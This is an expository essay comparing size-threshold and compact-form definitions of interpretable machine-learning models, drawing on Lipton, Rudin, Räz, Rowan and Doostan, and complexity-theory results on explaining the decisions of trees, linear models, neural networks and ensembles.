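# What counts as an interpretable model: size limits or compact form

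## The two definitions and how a model's size is counted

Interpretability in machine learning is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its output. People want it mostly when a model helps to decide something serious, such as a loan, a diagnosis or a prisoner's release, and a good score on test data isn't enough to show that the model should be relied on. But they disagree about what the word means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers repeatedly called models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, still find no clear definition in their field, and *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) makes much the same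 point about the wider literature.

The disagreement is partly about size. Some researchers call a model interpretable only if a person can take in all of it and work out its outputs, which rules out any model above some size. Others accept a concise model in a readable form, such as an equation, a decision tree or a short program, even if nobody could keep all of it in mind. The difference matters for oversight, the work of people who check an AI system, because a model can meet one definition and fail the other.

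### Four kinds of model

A trained model is a fixed function. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, describe it as a rule that turns an input into a prediction using parameters, which are numbers set by fitting the model to earlier data. In their view, a machine-learning model differs from a classical physical theory only in size.

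A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A reader can tell from the sign of an input's weight whether the output rises or falls as that input increases.

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. One test might be whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, and the answer determines which test comes next. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which holds the output. The depth of the tree is the number of tests on its longest path.

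Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data. The user supplies a library of operations (addition, multiplication, logarithms, sines), and the program combines them into candidate formulas and keeps the ones that fit. Genetic programming, the older and still common version, starts with a population of formulas and alters and recombines them over many rounds. Most programs also penalise length, so a much shorter formula can score better even if it is slightly less accurate.

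A neural network has several layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. The network can have millions or billions of weights.

Makke and Chawla (2023), in *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, compare three kinds of model on one problem. The data are the charges q₁ and q₂ of two particles, the distance r between them and the measured force F. A linear model, F = θ₀ + θ₁q₁ + θ₂q₂ + θ₃r, is easy to read, since a negative θ₃ means that the force falls as the distance grows, but it has the wrong form. A neural network should fit the data well, but a reader can't see in its layers how the force depends on charge and distance. Symbolic regression would ideally return Coulomb's law, k·q₁q₂/r², which is both short and correct. Makke and Chawla add that this formula is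 hard to find because the space of possible formulas is very large.

Anyone with access to the code can inspect every number in this example's network, so a person can technically interpret it. Gambhir and colleagues call interpreting it nearly impossible in practice and compare it to predicting the output of a pseudo-random number generator by reading its code.

### Lipton's three notions

Most of the later vocabulary comes from Lipton. He uses "transparency" to mean understanding how a model works, and he distinguishes three kinds, based on what a person understands: the entire model, its separate parts, or its training procedure.

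Simulatability concerns the entire model. Lipton calls a model transparent in the strictest sense if "a person can contemplate the entire model at once". He then restates this in terms of work, saying that a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton presents the two versions almost as one idea, and later authors tend to combine them. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, for example, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) count a model as simulatable if a human can inspect all of it at once and calculate its output.

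A person can take in a whole model at once only if it is small enough to hold in mind, but with paper, a calculator and patience they can step through a much larger one. A clerk could add up the 200 terms of a linear model without a mistake and still have no overview of how the model behaves.

Decomposability means that each part of a model, whether an input, a parameter or a calculation, has a meaning that someone can state on its own. For example, a test in a tree might be "blood pressure over 150", and a weight might represent the strength of an association. Because the inputs must be meaningful, models built on anonymised or heavily processed features don't qualify. Lipton warns against accepting such interpretations without question. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk, for example, may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and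 immune deficiency.

Size has much less bearing on decomposability. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that a user can read the components of a model without understanding the whole model. The clerk's 200-term model may be fully decomposable but far too large to contemplate at once. Conversely, a formula with three anonymous inputs is easy to work through but not decomposable, because nobody can state what it is about.

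Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. Billa and colleagues, who use Lipton's scheme to classify the methods in a benchmark, later applied the term instead to models whose steps from input to output can be inspected even though they yield no compact formula. One example is the nearest-neighbour method, which bases each prediction on the most similar stored cases. Neither usage has much bearing on the dispute about size, which is mainly about simulatability.

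### The size-threshold and compact-form definitions

The size-threshold definition follows from Lipton's strictest sense of interpretability, in which a model is interpretable only if it is small enough for a person to take in as a whole and work through. Lipton does not set the threshold. He grants that "reasonable" time is subjective, but suggests that, given the limits of human cognition, the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since three orders of magnitude separate a model with 10 terms from one with 10,000. He concludes that no family of models, including trees and linear models, is interpretable simply because of its type.

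The compact-form definition comes from Makke and Chawla, who call a model interpretable if a person can trace the relation between input and output, logically or mathematically, "in a succinct manner". They then restate this more broadly, saying that learned models are interpretable "if expressed as mathematical equations". This second version would include neural networks, which are also equations, yet Makke and Chawla write one out, as sums nested inside nonlinear functions, to illustrate a model that is not interpretable. Only the word "succinct" can exclude it, so the definition requires compactness as well as readable notation. It does not specify how long a succinct equation may be or refer to what any particular reader can follow.

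Gambhir and colleagues come close to the compact-form view when they liken interpretability to description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reproduces an object. That length does not depend on any test on people. But they also call interpretability subjective and let the model's designer or user decide what they can interpret, so they do not fully hold the compact-form view.

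Both definitions count Coulomb's law as interpretable and exclude a large neural network. They differ on models in between, such as a formula of 70 symbols, a tree with a thousand tests or a program of 200 lines.

Two other well-known definitions fall between these. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". Like the size-threshold view, this definition refers to a person, but it does not require that person to take in the whole model. Experiments establish whether the terms are understandable. The most demanding experiments test experts on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Less demanding ones give lay people a simplified task. The least demanding use no people and rely on a proxy measure, such as the depth of a tree.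 Doshi-Velez and Kim consider these most appropriate once tests on people have validated the proxy. Under this approach, a size limit would be an empirical finding. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) likewise treats "how sparse?" and "how long?" as empirical questions.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) argues that interpretability can have no all-purpose definition because it depends on the domain. She says an interpretable model usually has a constrained form, which makes it useful to someone or faithful to what experts know about the subject. For structured data, she says sparsity (few non-zero terms) is often a useful measure of interpretability because people can handle about 7±2 "cognitive entities" at once. She does not treat that figure as a limit on model size.

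Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, put the idea in mathematical form. Among the available models f, the developer looks for the one that minimises

average loss(f) + C × interpretability penalty(f), subject to an interpretability constraint on f.

The loss measures how badly the predictions miss the data, and the constant C sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a lower penalty. The expression can represent both definitions. A penalty on length favors short models but allows a longer one when the extra length improves accuracy enough, which is how the compact-form definition works in practice. A hard constraint, such as "no more than five tests deep", is a size cap.

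However, Rudin and colleagues do not equate interpretability with sparsity. They usually include sparsity in the definition for tabular data but not for photographs, because a classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. For most tabular problems, they generally prefer a model whose full calculations people can understand, which puts them closer to the size-threshold side than their general definition suggests.

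### Two ways to count, and no agreed limit

Anyone who accepts a size limit still has to decide whether to count whole-model size, which is how much there is to read in the entire model, or per-prediction size, which is the number of steps needed to compute one output. Lipton noted that the number of nodes in a decision tree can grow much faster than the length of the path from root to leaf, and suggested that simulatability may therefore have two subtypes.

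In a full tree, every test has two outcomes, so each level has twice as many tests as the level above. A full tree of depth d therefore has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(d−1) = 2^d − 1 tests and 2^d leaves. A single prediction follows one path and uses d tests.

| Depth | Tests in the whole tree | Leaves | Tests used for one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1,024 | 10 |
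| 15 | 32,767 | 32,768 | 15 |

Increasing a tree's depth from 3 to 10 makes a single prediction take up to about three times as long to trace and the whole tree up to about 146 times as long to read. These are upper limits because real trees usually have many branches that end before the maximum depth. In *Interpretability with Accurate Small Models*, Ghose and Ravindran (2019) trained a depth-5 tree with a standard algorithm and got far fewer than the possible 32 leaves.

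In a linear model, every term enters every prediction, so the whole model is the same size as the part used for one prediction. The same is true of an ordinary formula such as x₁x₂ − 2x₃, which has seven symbols if one counts each operation, variable and constant, and each evaluation uses all seven. A program can be much smaller than the computation needed for one prediction, because three lines with a loop may need a million steps to produce one output. Compact form therefore guarantees at most that the whole model is small, and a person may still be unable to trace a prediction by hand.

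People who build small models mostly leave open where the limit lies. Ghose and Ravindran note that there is no standard notion of size, either across families of models or within one. For a tree it could be the depth or the number of leaves, and for a boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many trees, it could be the depth of each tree, the number of trees, or both. They consider it obvious that a tree of depth 5 is easier to understand than one of depth 50, but they ask, without answering, whether trees stay interpretable up to depth 5 or depth 10. In a companion paper, *Learning Interpretable Models Using an Oracle* (2019), they say that some people might accept depth 15 while others would stop at 10, and call this a matter of opinion. A full tree of depth 15 is about a thousand times larger than one of depth 5, so Lipton's several orders of magnitude is a fair description of the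 disagreement.

Molnar and colleagues are no more exact. They write that deep trees and linear models with hundreds of features are "not that interpretable anymore", but give no figure. Benchmark designers have to pick a number. Billa and colleagues limit their standard decision trees to a depth of 6, which allows up to 63 tests, and cap the size of their symbolic-regression formulas at a value between 15 and 70. They class both kinds of model as simulatable. They based these caps on common practice and a preference for simple models, not on tests with people, and they say they did not try to measure interpretability itself because there is no accepted metric.

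### Four tasks for the people who oversee a model

A useful way to compare the two definitions is to ask what a model that meets each one allows a person to do, since how people use the term will not settle which definition is better. For oversight, the four tasks that matter most are tracing a decision, predicting the model's behaviour on new inputs, finding its faults, and contesting or stopping its decisions.

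Tracing a decision means following the steps from one input to one output. The effort depends on the per-prediction size, so a deep tree can be easy to trace. Ten tests are quick to read even if the tree contains a thousand others. Each step must also be meaningful to the reader, so tracing depends on decomposability too.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a direct test of prediction, which they call forward simulation. A person receives an explanation and an input and must state what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. For a single input, this can be the same work as tracing. Predicting behaviour over a whole range of inputs takes more work, and a short formula helps with this in a way that a step count doesn't measure. Gambhir and colleagues note that a physicist can predict closed orbits from the form of Newton's law of gravity, without data or the value of the gravitational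 constant.

The same law shows how a reader can find faults. A user can see from its form that distances close to zero should be avoided, a limit that would stay hidden in a less interpretable model. In a tree, the size of the whole model matters much more for finding faults than for tracing a case. Someone who follows one case through a full tree of depth 10 reads 10 tests and never sees the other 1,013, any of which may contain the mistake.

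Lipton argues that an explanation lets people contest a decision only if it presents clear reasoning based on falsifiable propositions and offers some way to change the decision when one of them proves false. Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual simulation tests a related skill, whether a person given an input and an output can work out what would have to change for the model to reach a different result. To stop a decision, a person must also understand it in time. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that people must quickly understand choices at a bedside or in a running plant, while a user doing scientific or anti-discrimination work may be willing to spend hours. "Reasonable time" therefore depends on the setting, and the same tree may be small enough for an auditor but too large for a nurse who has to decide whether to override its decision.

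## Philosophical arguments on whether a short formula is enough

The argument for a size limit is that decision trees and linear models are considered interpretable because people can follow them, so a tree too large for anyone to follow should not count as interpretable. Lipton goes further, saying that deep trees, unwieldy rule lists and linear models with very many inputs could all be less transparent than a compact neural network.

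A small example makes this plausible. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters, and a person with a calculator can work out a prediction in 21 steps. A linear model with 500 inputs needs 500 multiplications for one prediction, and a full tree of depth 10 contains 1,023 tests. But a single prediction from the tree uses only 10 of those tests, fewer than the network's 21 steps. Lipton's claim about trees is therefore right if size means the size of the whole model, but doubtful if it means the number of steps in one prediction. The small network also isn't transparent in every sense. It is simulatable but not decomposable, because nobody can say what its hidden units stand for.

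Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, gives a different argument that only small trees are interpretable. A tree that can grow without limit can fit any finite set of data perfectly, however complicated the pattern, so it can agree with functions that no one could understand. The same reasoning applies to equations, since a polynomial with enough terms can pass through any finite set of points.

### Whether any limit is arbitrary

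Supporters of compact form can reply that any size limit is arbitrary. If a formula of 20 symbols is interpretable, it is hard to see why one of 21 should not be. The suggested figures also vary. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) says readers may begin to struggle at roughly 10 or 20 nodes, while Billa and colleagues allowed formulas of up to 70 nodes in their benchmark.

This is a good objection to an exact cut-off, but it doesn't show that size is irrelevant. No exact temperature separates warm water from hot, but water can still be too hot to touch. The compact-form definition has the same problem, because someone has to decide when an equation stops being succinct.

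Räz avoids the cut-off by treating interpretability as a matter of degree. A tree becomes less interpretable as it grows, so nobody has to define "small". A yes-or-no definition could still require a minimum degree of interpretability, but it would need a single scale and a reason for choosing that minimum. Räz doubts that there is a single scale. In his account, interpretability depends on the number of inputs, the size of the model, how far the output departs from a straight line as one input changes, and how the inputs interact. A model can be more interpretable in one of these respects and less in another. A small tree may involve interactions among several inputs and still be easy to understand, because each interaction is a sequence of yes-or-no tests.

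He also finds that people understand linear models and trees in different ways. In a linear model, the same change in an input always produces the same change in the output, so a reader who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. A tree divides the inputs into regions and gives each region a constant output. The reader can't infer one region's output from another's, and so has to understand the whole division.

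A size cap therefore means different things for linear models and decision trees. Suppose a lender's linear model has 200 terms, one of which is income. A reader can look up that term to see how an extra €1,000 of income changes every applicant's score. In a tree with 200 leaves, the same €1,000 may change the score for some applicants but not others, and the reader may have to check much of the tree to find out which.

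Räz also looks at two more general kinds of model. A generalised additive model replaces each straight line in a linear model with a curve, which a reader can plot and inspect on its own. Multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, add and multiply pieces of straight lines, combining features of linear models and trees. The standard score for choosing among MARS models penalises linear and tree-like complexity separately. Räz finds no theoretical justification for any particular balance between the two penalties, so even within MARS there is no neutral way to say which model is simpler.

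He notes that mathematicians prove different propositions by different methods and can still say clearly whether a given proof is acceptable, so he does not conclude that interpretability is ill-defined. On this view, a size limit might be reasonable for one kind of tree used for one purpose, even though no single number would work for every type of model.

### What a reader can do with a formula

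Supporters of compact form can also object to the idea that a person must contemplate a whole model at once. Engineers and scientists rarely work like that; they use paper and software, and may spend days on one equation. Lipton's step-by-step version of simulatability already allows for paper, so this objection raises the size limit without removing it. How far depends on the reader. According to *Evolving Explanations* (2026), even relatively small formulas can be hard to interpret for subject experts without a strong mathematical background.

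A better argument for compact form is that people can reason from a formula itself, as physicists do with Newton's law of gravity, without tracing predictions one by one. Rowan and Doostan describe a thought experiment about a beam that is fixed at one end and has a force F applied to the other. From measurements, a regression program might return

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²,

where u is how far the free end moves and both coefficients are positive. Differentiating gives λ₁ − 2λ₂F, so each extra unit of force moves the end less than the one before. A specialist in solid mechanics will recognise this as stiffening and can compare it with theory. The derivative reaches zero at F = λ₁/2λ₂, which puts an upper bound of λ₁²/4λ₂ on the displacement.

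For example, if λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is 0.1, the displacement peaks at 10 when the force is 10 and returns to zero when the force is 20. A real beam doesn't straighten when someone pushes it harder, so the engineer knows not to use the formula for forces above 10. Someone who had only traced predictions for smaller forces would not have discovered this.

This is possible because the formula is short. Software can differentiate a neural network too, but the result is about as hard to read as the network. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) similarly distinguishes concise equations, which suit mathematical analysis, from arbitrary formulas, which are unlikely to count as transparent. The paper adds that formulas are often an inefficient way to describe fairly simple relationships, since a curve that is easy to read from a plot may need a long equation. It therefore proposes models that combine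 plotted curves with arithmetic operations.

An exact formula is also useful for checking explanations of a model. A language model's explanation of a mathematical model may be fluent and still misdescribe the mathematics, so the method in *Evolving Explanations* translates each explanation back into a formula and compares it with the original.

### Short equations with no known mechanism

Räz deals only with understanding a model, which he separates from using the model to understand the world. Rowan and Doostan address the use of models to understand the world. They argue that researchers who search for scientific equations have confused interpretability with sparsity, by which they mean a compact expression made of familiar functions.

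Rowan and Doostan reviewed 16 papers and found that all equate interpretability with sparsity. Eight also equate it with transparency, meaning that an analyst can look at an expression and easily infer its behaviour over a wide range of inputs. Only two also connect it with mechanism, the physical meaning of the expression. The tally depends partly on judgement, because many of the papers never define interpretability. At least one does not mention the word, and Rowan and Doostan inferred its sparsity view from a comparison with Kepler.

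Their main argument reuses the beam equation. Suppose F is now the hours a student studies and u is the student's test score relative to the average. The equation is as short as before, and a reader can still calculate its peak, but its two terms no longer have an obvious meaning. The reader knew from physics that the falling part of the beam's curve was an error. A fall in test scores after many hours of study, however, might be a real effect of exhaustion or a result of fitting a simple curve to too little data, and the reader can't tell which from the equation. Someone overseeing the model can trace a decision and predict the output as well as before, but can no longer recognise a fault.

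The beam equation has a different weakness. An engineer who can interpret both terms already knew about elasticity and stiffening, and so learns little from the model that is fundamentally new. Rowan and Doostan's second example shows what happens when a program finds something that the scientist did not know. It describes how the concentration c of a substance changes over time t and along a line x:

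∂c/∂t + λ₁ ∂c/∂x − λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² − λ₃c + λ₄ |∂c/∂x| c = 0.

The first term is the rate of change over time, and the next three represent advection (the substance moving with a current), diffusion and chemical reaction. The last term is just as short but matches no known mechanism. If λ₄ is positive, it removes the substance fastest where the concentration is high and changes steeply from place to place. A reader can describe this effect but can't explain why anything would behave that way.

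One might object that the term is unfamiliar because it is unphysical. Rowan and Doostan reply that scientists could never discover anything new if they had to be able to tell meaningful terms from meaningless ones in advance.

They contrast this equation with a published formula for the energy stored in a stretched material. The formula fills a whole line with nested logarithms and exponentials, and nobody can see from it how the energy depends on the deformation. They still call it interpretable because its role in the theory of materials is clear, and they would say the same of a full neural network in that role.

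Such formulas look short partly because of their notation. Each of the three symbols in the energy formula stands for a calculation on the deformation of the material. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) points out more generally that a symbol in an equation may group together many more complex objects. It also gives the example of the Black–Scholes equation for pricing financial derivatives, which people can use properly only if they understand its assumptions.

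Researchers in equation discovery often cite Kepler's three laws as the model of what they hope to achieve. Planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, the line from a planet to the Sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its orbit's semi-major axis, which is half the longest diameter. Under the third law, a planet four times as far from the Sun takes eight times as long to go round it. Anyone could use the laws to make predictions, but Kepler did not know why they held. Rowan and Doostan say that the laws became interpretable only 70 years later, when Newton derived them from his mechanics and the law of gravity. Astronomers could also use Newton's theory to work out where Kepler's laws fail, which happens because the planets' gravity pulls one another slightly off their ellipses.

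Rowan and Doostan then propose their own definition for the physical sciences. A learned model is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical component of a model derived this way. The formula for stored energy qualifies as an empirical component. The definition does not mention length. Which principles count as basic depends on the field, since an engineer may take thermodynamics as given while a statistical physicist derives it from more basic principles.

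They still see some value in short equations. Scientists are much more likely to find a derivation for a three-term equation than for a neural network, so a sparse result "leaves the door open for future interpretation". Kepler's laws helped confirm Newton's theory for this reason. The benefit is doubtful for empirical components, which scientists measure and do not try to derive.

If interpreting a law means deriving it from basic principles, the basic principles themselves cannot be interpreted. If a program discovered a new basic principle, that principle would be uninterpretable under the definition, however short and accurate it was. Rowan and Doostan accept this consequence and defend it as standard practice in the philosophy of science, where explanations have to stop somewhere. They point out that Huygens found the idea of gravitational attraction absurd. Scientists became familiar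 with gravity through long use, and Rowan and Doostan think that familiarity takes the place of an interpretation.

For oversight, the definition is both too generous and too strict. It would count a huge neural network as interpretable if the network represented stored energy, even though an engineer who knew what the output meant could not check it by reading the network. And no model of loan repayment could qualify, because lenders have no basic principles to derive one from. Rowan and Doostan intended neither use, and they say that safety, ethics and trust matter more when people apply science than when they look for its laws. But the point of the study-hours example holds well beyond physics. A short formula helps people find faults only if they know enough about the subject to recognise a wrong answer.

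### Meaningful input variables

A model can satisfy either definition even if its inputs mean nothing to the reader. Some of the equation-discovery papers that Rowan and Doostan discuss use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few numbers, and then search for a short equation relating those numbers. One paper describes its models as "sparse and hence interpretable". Rowan and Doostan say that another gives no indication of how anyone could interpret the compressed numbers. The equation is short partly because the network has already reduced the data to a few numbers, so a fair count of the whole model's size would include the network.

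Adjusting data to make a model fairer can also make the model harder to interpret. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) studied how to assign unemployed people in Switzerland to labour market programmes. To stop the assignments from depending on sensitive attributes such as gender, they adjusted the other inputs to remove any statistical link with those attributes, then trained a decision tree on the adjusted data. The tests in such a tree use adjusted quantities that a caseworker can't look up in a person's file. The researchers therefore added a step that translates the tree back into the original inputs while keeping the assignments fair. In their application, the fairness requirement reduced average employment chances only slightly compared with an ordinary tree.

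A decision tree that tests adjusted quantities is no larger than an ordinary tree of the same depth, so counting its tests would not reveal that its inputs are hard to understand. A size limit needs a separate requirement that the people who check the model can understand its inputs.

### Readers with different goals

Whether people can understand a model also depends on who they are and what they want to do with it. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, complains that researchers often say doctors will reject a black box but rarely ask doctors what they want. He says that a linear model is interpretable in the sense that it is simple, but it doesn't explain how the world works. Human decision-makers, by contrast, can explain their actions by referring to how the world works, even though nobody can inspect the process in their heads.

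Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, conclude that intelligibility is not a property of a model on its own. They distinguish three groups by their goals, using a face-recognition system as the example:

- Affectees are people whom the system's decisions affect, such as someone it identifies in a photograph. They need to know which changes to the input would have changed the result.
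- Users apply the system to images. They need to know what it is for and when it works acceptably.
- Engineers want to improve or adapt the system, so they need to know how it works inside.

An Affectee's knowledge can be entirely accurate without including any of the system's internal steps. In Zhou and Danks's example, a person may know that a system computes x² − y² without knowing how. It might square both numbers and subtract, or multiply (x + y) by (x − y). By the same reasoning, a deep network can be intelligible to Affectees, because someone can test how its output changes with its input, but it is almost never intelligible to Engineers.

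This weakens the size threshold as a general definition, since many people can get what they need from a system they could never work through. The problem is smaller when the threshold serves as a standard for auditors. Zhou and Danks sort people by goal rather than job, so anyone who wants to understand the inner workings counts as an Engineer, including an auditor looking for hidden faults.

Zhou and Danks also accept that false statements can make a system more intelligible. A simplified description may help a User and be wrong only about conditions that the User never meets. This is reasonable for everyday use but risky for oversight because conditions change. It also conflicts with Lipton's requirement that explanations give people falsifiable propositions. Someone who uses such a description to contest a decision may be arguing against reasons that the system never used.

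Access to the model also matters. Companies often want to keep a system's internal details secret, and Zhou and Danks note that only Engineers need them. Gambhir and colleagues' account of what it takes to understand a model fully includes openness, documentation, and whether people can query the model and could retrain it. A three-term formula that a company refuses to publish is of little use to an outside auditor. In AI safety, the forum essay *an analytic perspective on ai alignment* holds that transparency methods need only inform developers, who would presumably not deploy a catastrophically bad system. If they did deploy one, people outside the company would have no way to check it.

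### Systems that outperform people

Developers often want AI systems to do better than people, and a strict size threshold seems to rule such systems out. The LessWrong post *one way to think about ml transparency* argues that if a person could step through a system's procedure in reasonable time and reach the same decisions, that person would perform as well as the system. A system that outperforms people therefore can't be simulatable in this sense. The post's example is Monte Carlo tree search, a game-playing method that explores many possible sequences of moves and chooses the move with the best results. Programmers understand the method well, but a person can't carry out a powerful version of it during a game, so it is not interpretable under the strict definition.

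A commenter objected that training might discover a very simple rule that nobody had thought of. People could follow the rule, but it would still outperform anyone who did not know it. Kepler's third law was a rule of this kind. The argument therefore works only for systems that outperform people who have the system's procedure and a reasonable amount of time to use it. That includes a large game search, but not every model that beats an unaided expert.

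The post's solution is to divide simulatability into two kinds. Decision simulatability is Lipton's version, in which a person can work through the algorithm step by step to reproduce its output for any input. Theory simulatability means that a person can study the algorithm for a few hours and then run it with a pen and a blank sheet of paper, however long that takes. Monte Carlo tree search has theory simulatability, but a large neural network does not, because nobody can memorise its weights in a few hours.

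Theory simulatability is close to the compact-form definition. It places no limit on per-prediction size, but it restricts the model's description to what a person can learn in a few hours. A commenter pointed out that large decision trees fail as well, and the post's writer agreed. Another commenter suggested that the real distinction is compressibility, since a person with enough paper and time can simulate any program. Compressibility still differs from theory simulatability, because an algorithm may have a short description that nobody can find, which is no help to a person with a few hours to study.

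Commenters also asked why a neural network should not count as interpretable if a person could learn the training method and repeat the training on paper. The writer replied that this would make the training procedure transparent, but not the trained model. The person would also have to memorise the training data and the random starting values.

Under this division, a short program that runs for a long time can still count as interpretable. An expert who knows how a tree search works can explain its purpose, look for mistakes in its design and say what kinds of position it is likely to misjudge. The post argues that this kind of understanding matters more for long-term safety than knowing the reasons for any single decision, because the main concern is whether a system follows a harmful general policy.

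The expert still can't confirm that a particular move is the one the method should produce without doing the whole calculation or trusting another computer to do it. Knowing the method also doesn't show that the running code follows it. If the search uses a trained neural network to judge positions, the expert may understand the search completely without knowing why the network scores one position above another. Theory simulatability is therefore little help to someone who wants to contest a particular decision or has to stop it within seconds.

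A related gap appears when the theory is only an approximation. The post discusses a method by Wu and colleagues that trains a neural network so that a small decision tree can imitate it. In their tests, the tree and network agreed on about 85–90% of cases. A commenter asked what would happen if something went wrong in one of the remaining 10–15%, and the post's writer had no good answer. The tree is short and readable, but in those cases it describes a decision the network did not make.

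## Mathematical results on model size and explanation

Whether a person can follow a model depends on the person, so some researchers have looked for substitutes that they can define exactly and prove results about. Some measure how much computation it takes to explain a decision. Others limit the length of an explanation, or the ways a formula may combine its inputs, and then work out how large the model can become.

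### How hard it is to answer questions about a decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, rank types of model by how hard it is to answer questions about single decisions. They assume that every input and output is either yes or no.

Suppose a lender gives applicants 4 points for a steady job, 3 for owning a home, 2 for savings and 1 for being an existing customer, and approves anyone with at least 5 points. An applicant who meets all four conditions has 10 points and gets the loan. The three main questions about this decision are:

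- How few inputs would have to change to reverse it? Here it takes two. Without the job and the home the applicant has only 3 points, but losing any one condition leaves at least 6.
- What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it, whatever the others are? A steady job and a home are enough, and no single condition is. Barceló and colleagues call such a set a sufficient reason.
- If the lender knows only some of the inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? For an applicant with a steady job, seven of the eight combinations do. This is called counting completions.

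A person can answer all three questions by hand for four inputs. Forty inputs have about a trillion combinations, so it matters whether a computer can find the answers without trying them all.

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the computing time grows as the problem gets larger. A problem is tractable if the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most experts believe that none exists. #P-complete problems ask for a count, and experts believe they are harder still. Barceló and colleagues obtained these results, including one for the simpler task of checking a proposed sufficient reason:

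| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | Tractable | Tractable | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Tractable | Harder than NP-complete |
| Whether a given set is a sufficient reason | Tractable | Tractable | As hard as NP-complete |
| Counting completions | Tractable | #P-complete | #P-complete |

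Neural networks are never easier than trees or linear models, which fits the common view of them. But whether trees or linear models are easier depends on the question. A computer can find the smallest sufficient reason in a linear model by taking the inputs in order of their points, largest first. In a tree, the path to a leaf gives a sufficient reason, but a smaller one may exist because other branches can end in the same answer, and finding the smallest is NP-complete.

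Counting is easy in a tree because a leaf three tests down covers exactly one-eighth of all combinations, provided no path tests the same input twice, so a computer can add up the leaves. In a linear model, it has to count the combinations of weights that reach the threshold, and nobody knows a fast exact method for this in general. However, a fast exact method exists when the weights are small whole numbers, and a computer can always get a good estimate quickly. Neural networks have no such exact method, even when the weights are small whole numbers, and a computer can't always get a good estimate quickly.

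So there is no overall ranking of trees and linear models, which supports Räz's doubt that interpretability has a single scale. Barceló and colleagues find a coarse ranking among neural networks of different depths. They show that reversing a decision is a harder problem for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided that the weights have few digits and an unproven assumption about complexity classes holds.

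All these results describe how the computation needed grows across a whole family of models. A tree with eight leaves and a tree with a million are in the same family, and a computer can count completions for both. Judging interpretability by family conflicts with Lipton's view that no family is interpretable just because of its type. It is reasonable if the overseer has software, which could tell a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval.

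But computing time is a poor guide to what people find difficult. A neural network with five yes-or-no inputs has only 32 possible cases, so a person with a table of its outputs can answer every question about it, even though answering such questions is intractable for networks in general. By contrast, nobody can read a tree with a million leaves. Barceló and colleagues note that their results concern the worst case and depend on which questions one asks, and they don't claim to have found the right notion of interpretability.

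### Combining several models

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. For one linear model, a computer can quickly find the fewest changes that reverse a decision, or check a proposed sufficient reason. Bassan and colleagues find that even the checking becomes intractable, as does finding the fewest changes, for an ensemble of just two linear models.

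The proof uses the subset sum problem, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact target. One linear model can test whether a total is at least the target, and another can test whether it is at most the target. If the ensemble accepts an input only when both tests pass, finding an accepted input means solving the subset sum problem.

Tree ensembles differ in that a computer can answer most of the questions when the number of trees is small. If an ensemble has k trees with m leaves each, there are at most m^k combinations of one leaf from each tree, and the computer can go through them all. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-hard even for one tree. For a fixed number of trees, though, a computer can quickly find a sufficient reason from which no input can be dropped, which may not be the smallest.

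Making the individual models smaller doesn't solve the problem if there are many of them. A hundred trees of depth 3 contain at most 700 tests but can have up to 8^100 leaf combinations, a number with 91 digits. Two full trees of depth 10 contain more tests, 2,046, but have only about a million combinations. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. A developer who had to keep every tree below a certain depth might use many shallow trees instead.

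The advice is still sound for a person who wants to trace one case, because two trees of depth 10 need up to 20 tests and a hundred trees of depth 3 need up to 300, but it is less helpful to someone who has to read the whole model. The result for linear models has even less to do with tracing. A clerk can add up two sets of points almost as easily as one, so a pair of small linear models remains simulatable. But saying which inputs mattered becomes intractable as the number of inputs grows.

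### Limiting the length of explanations

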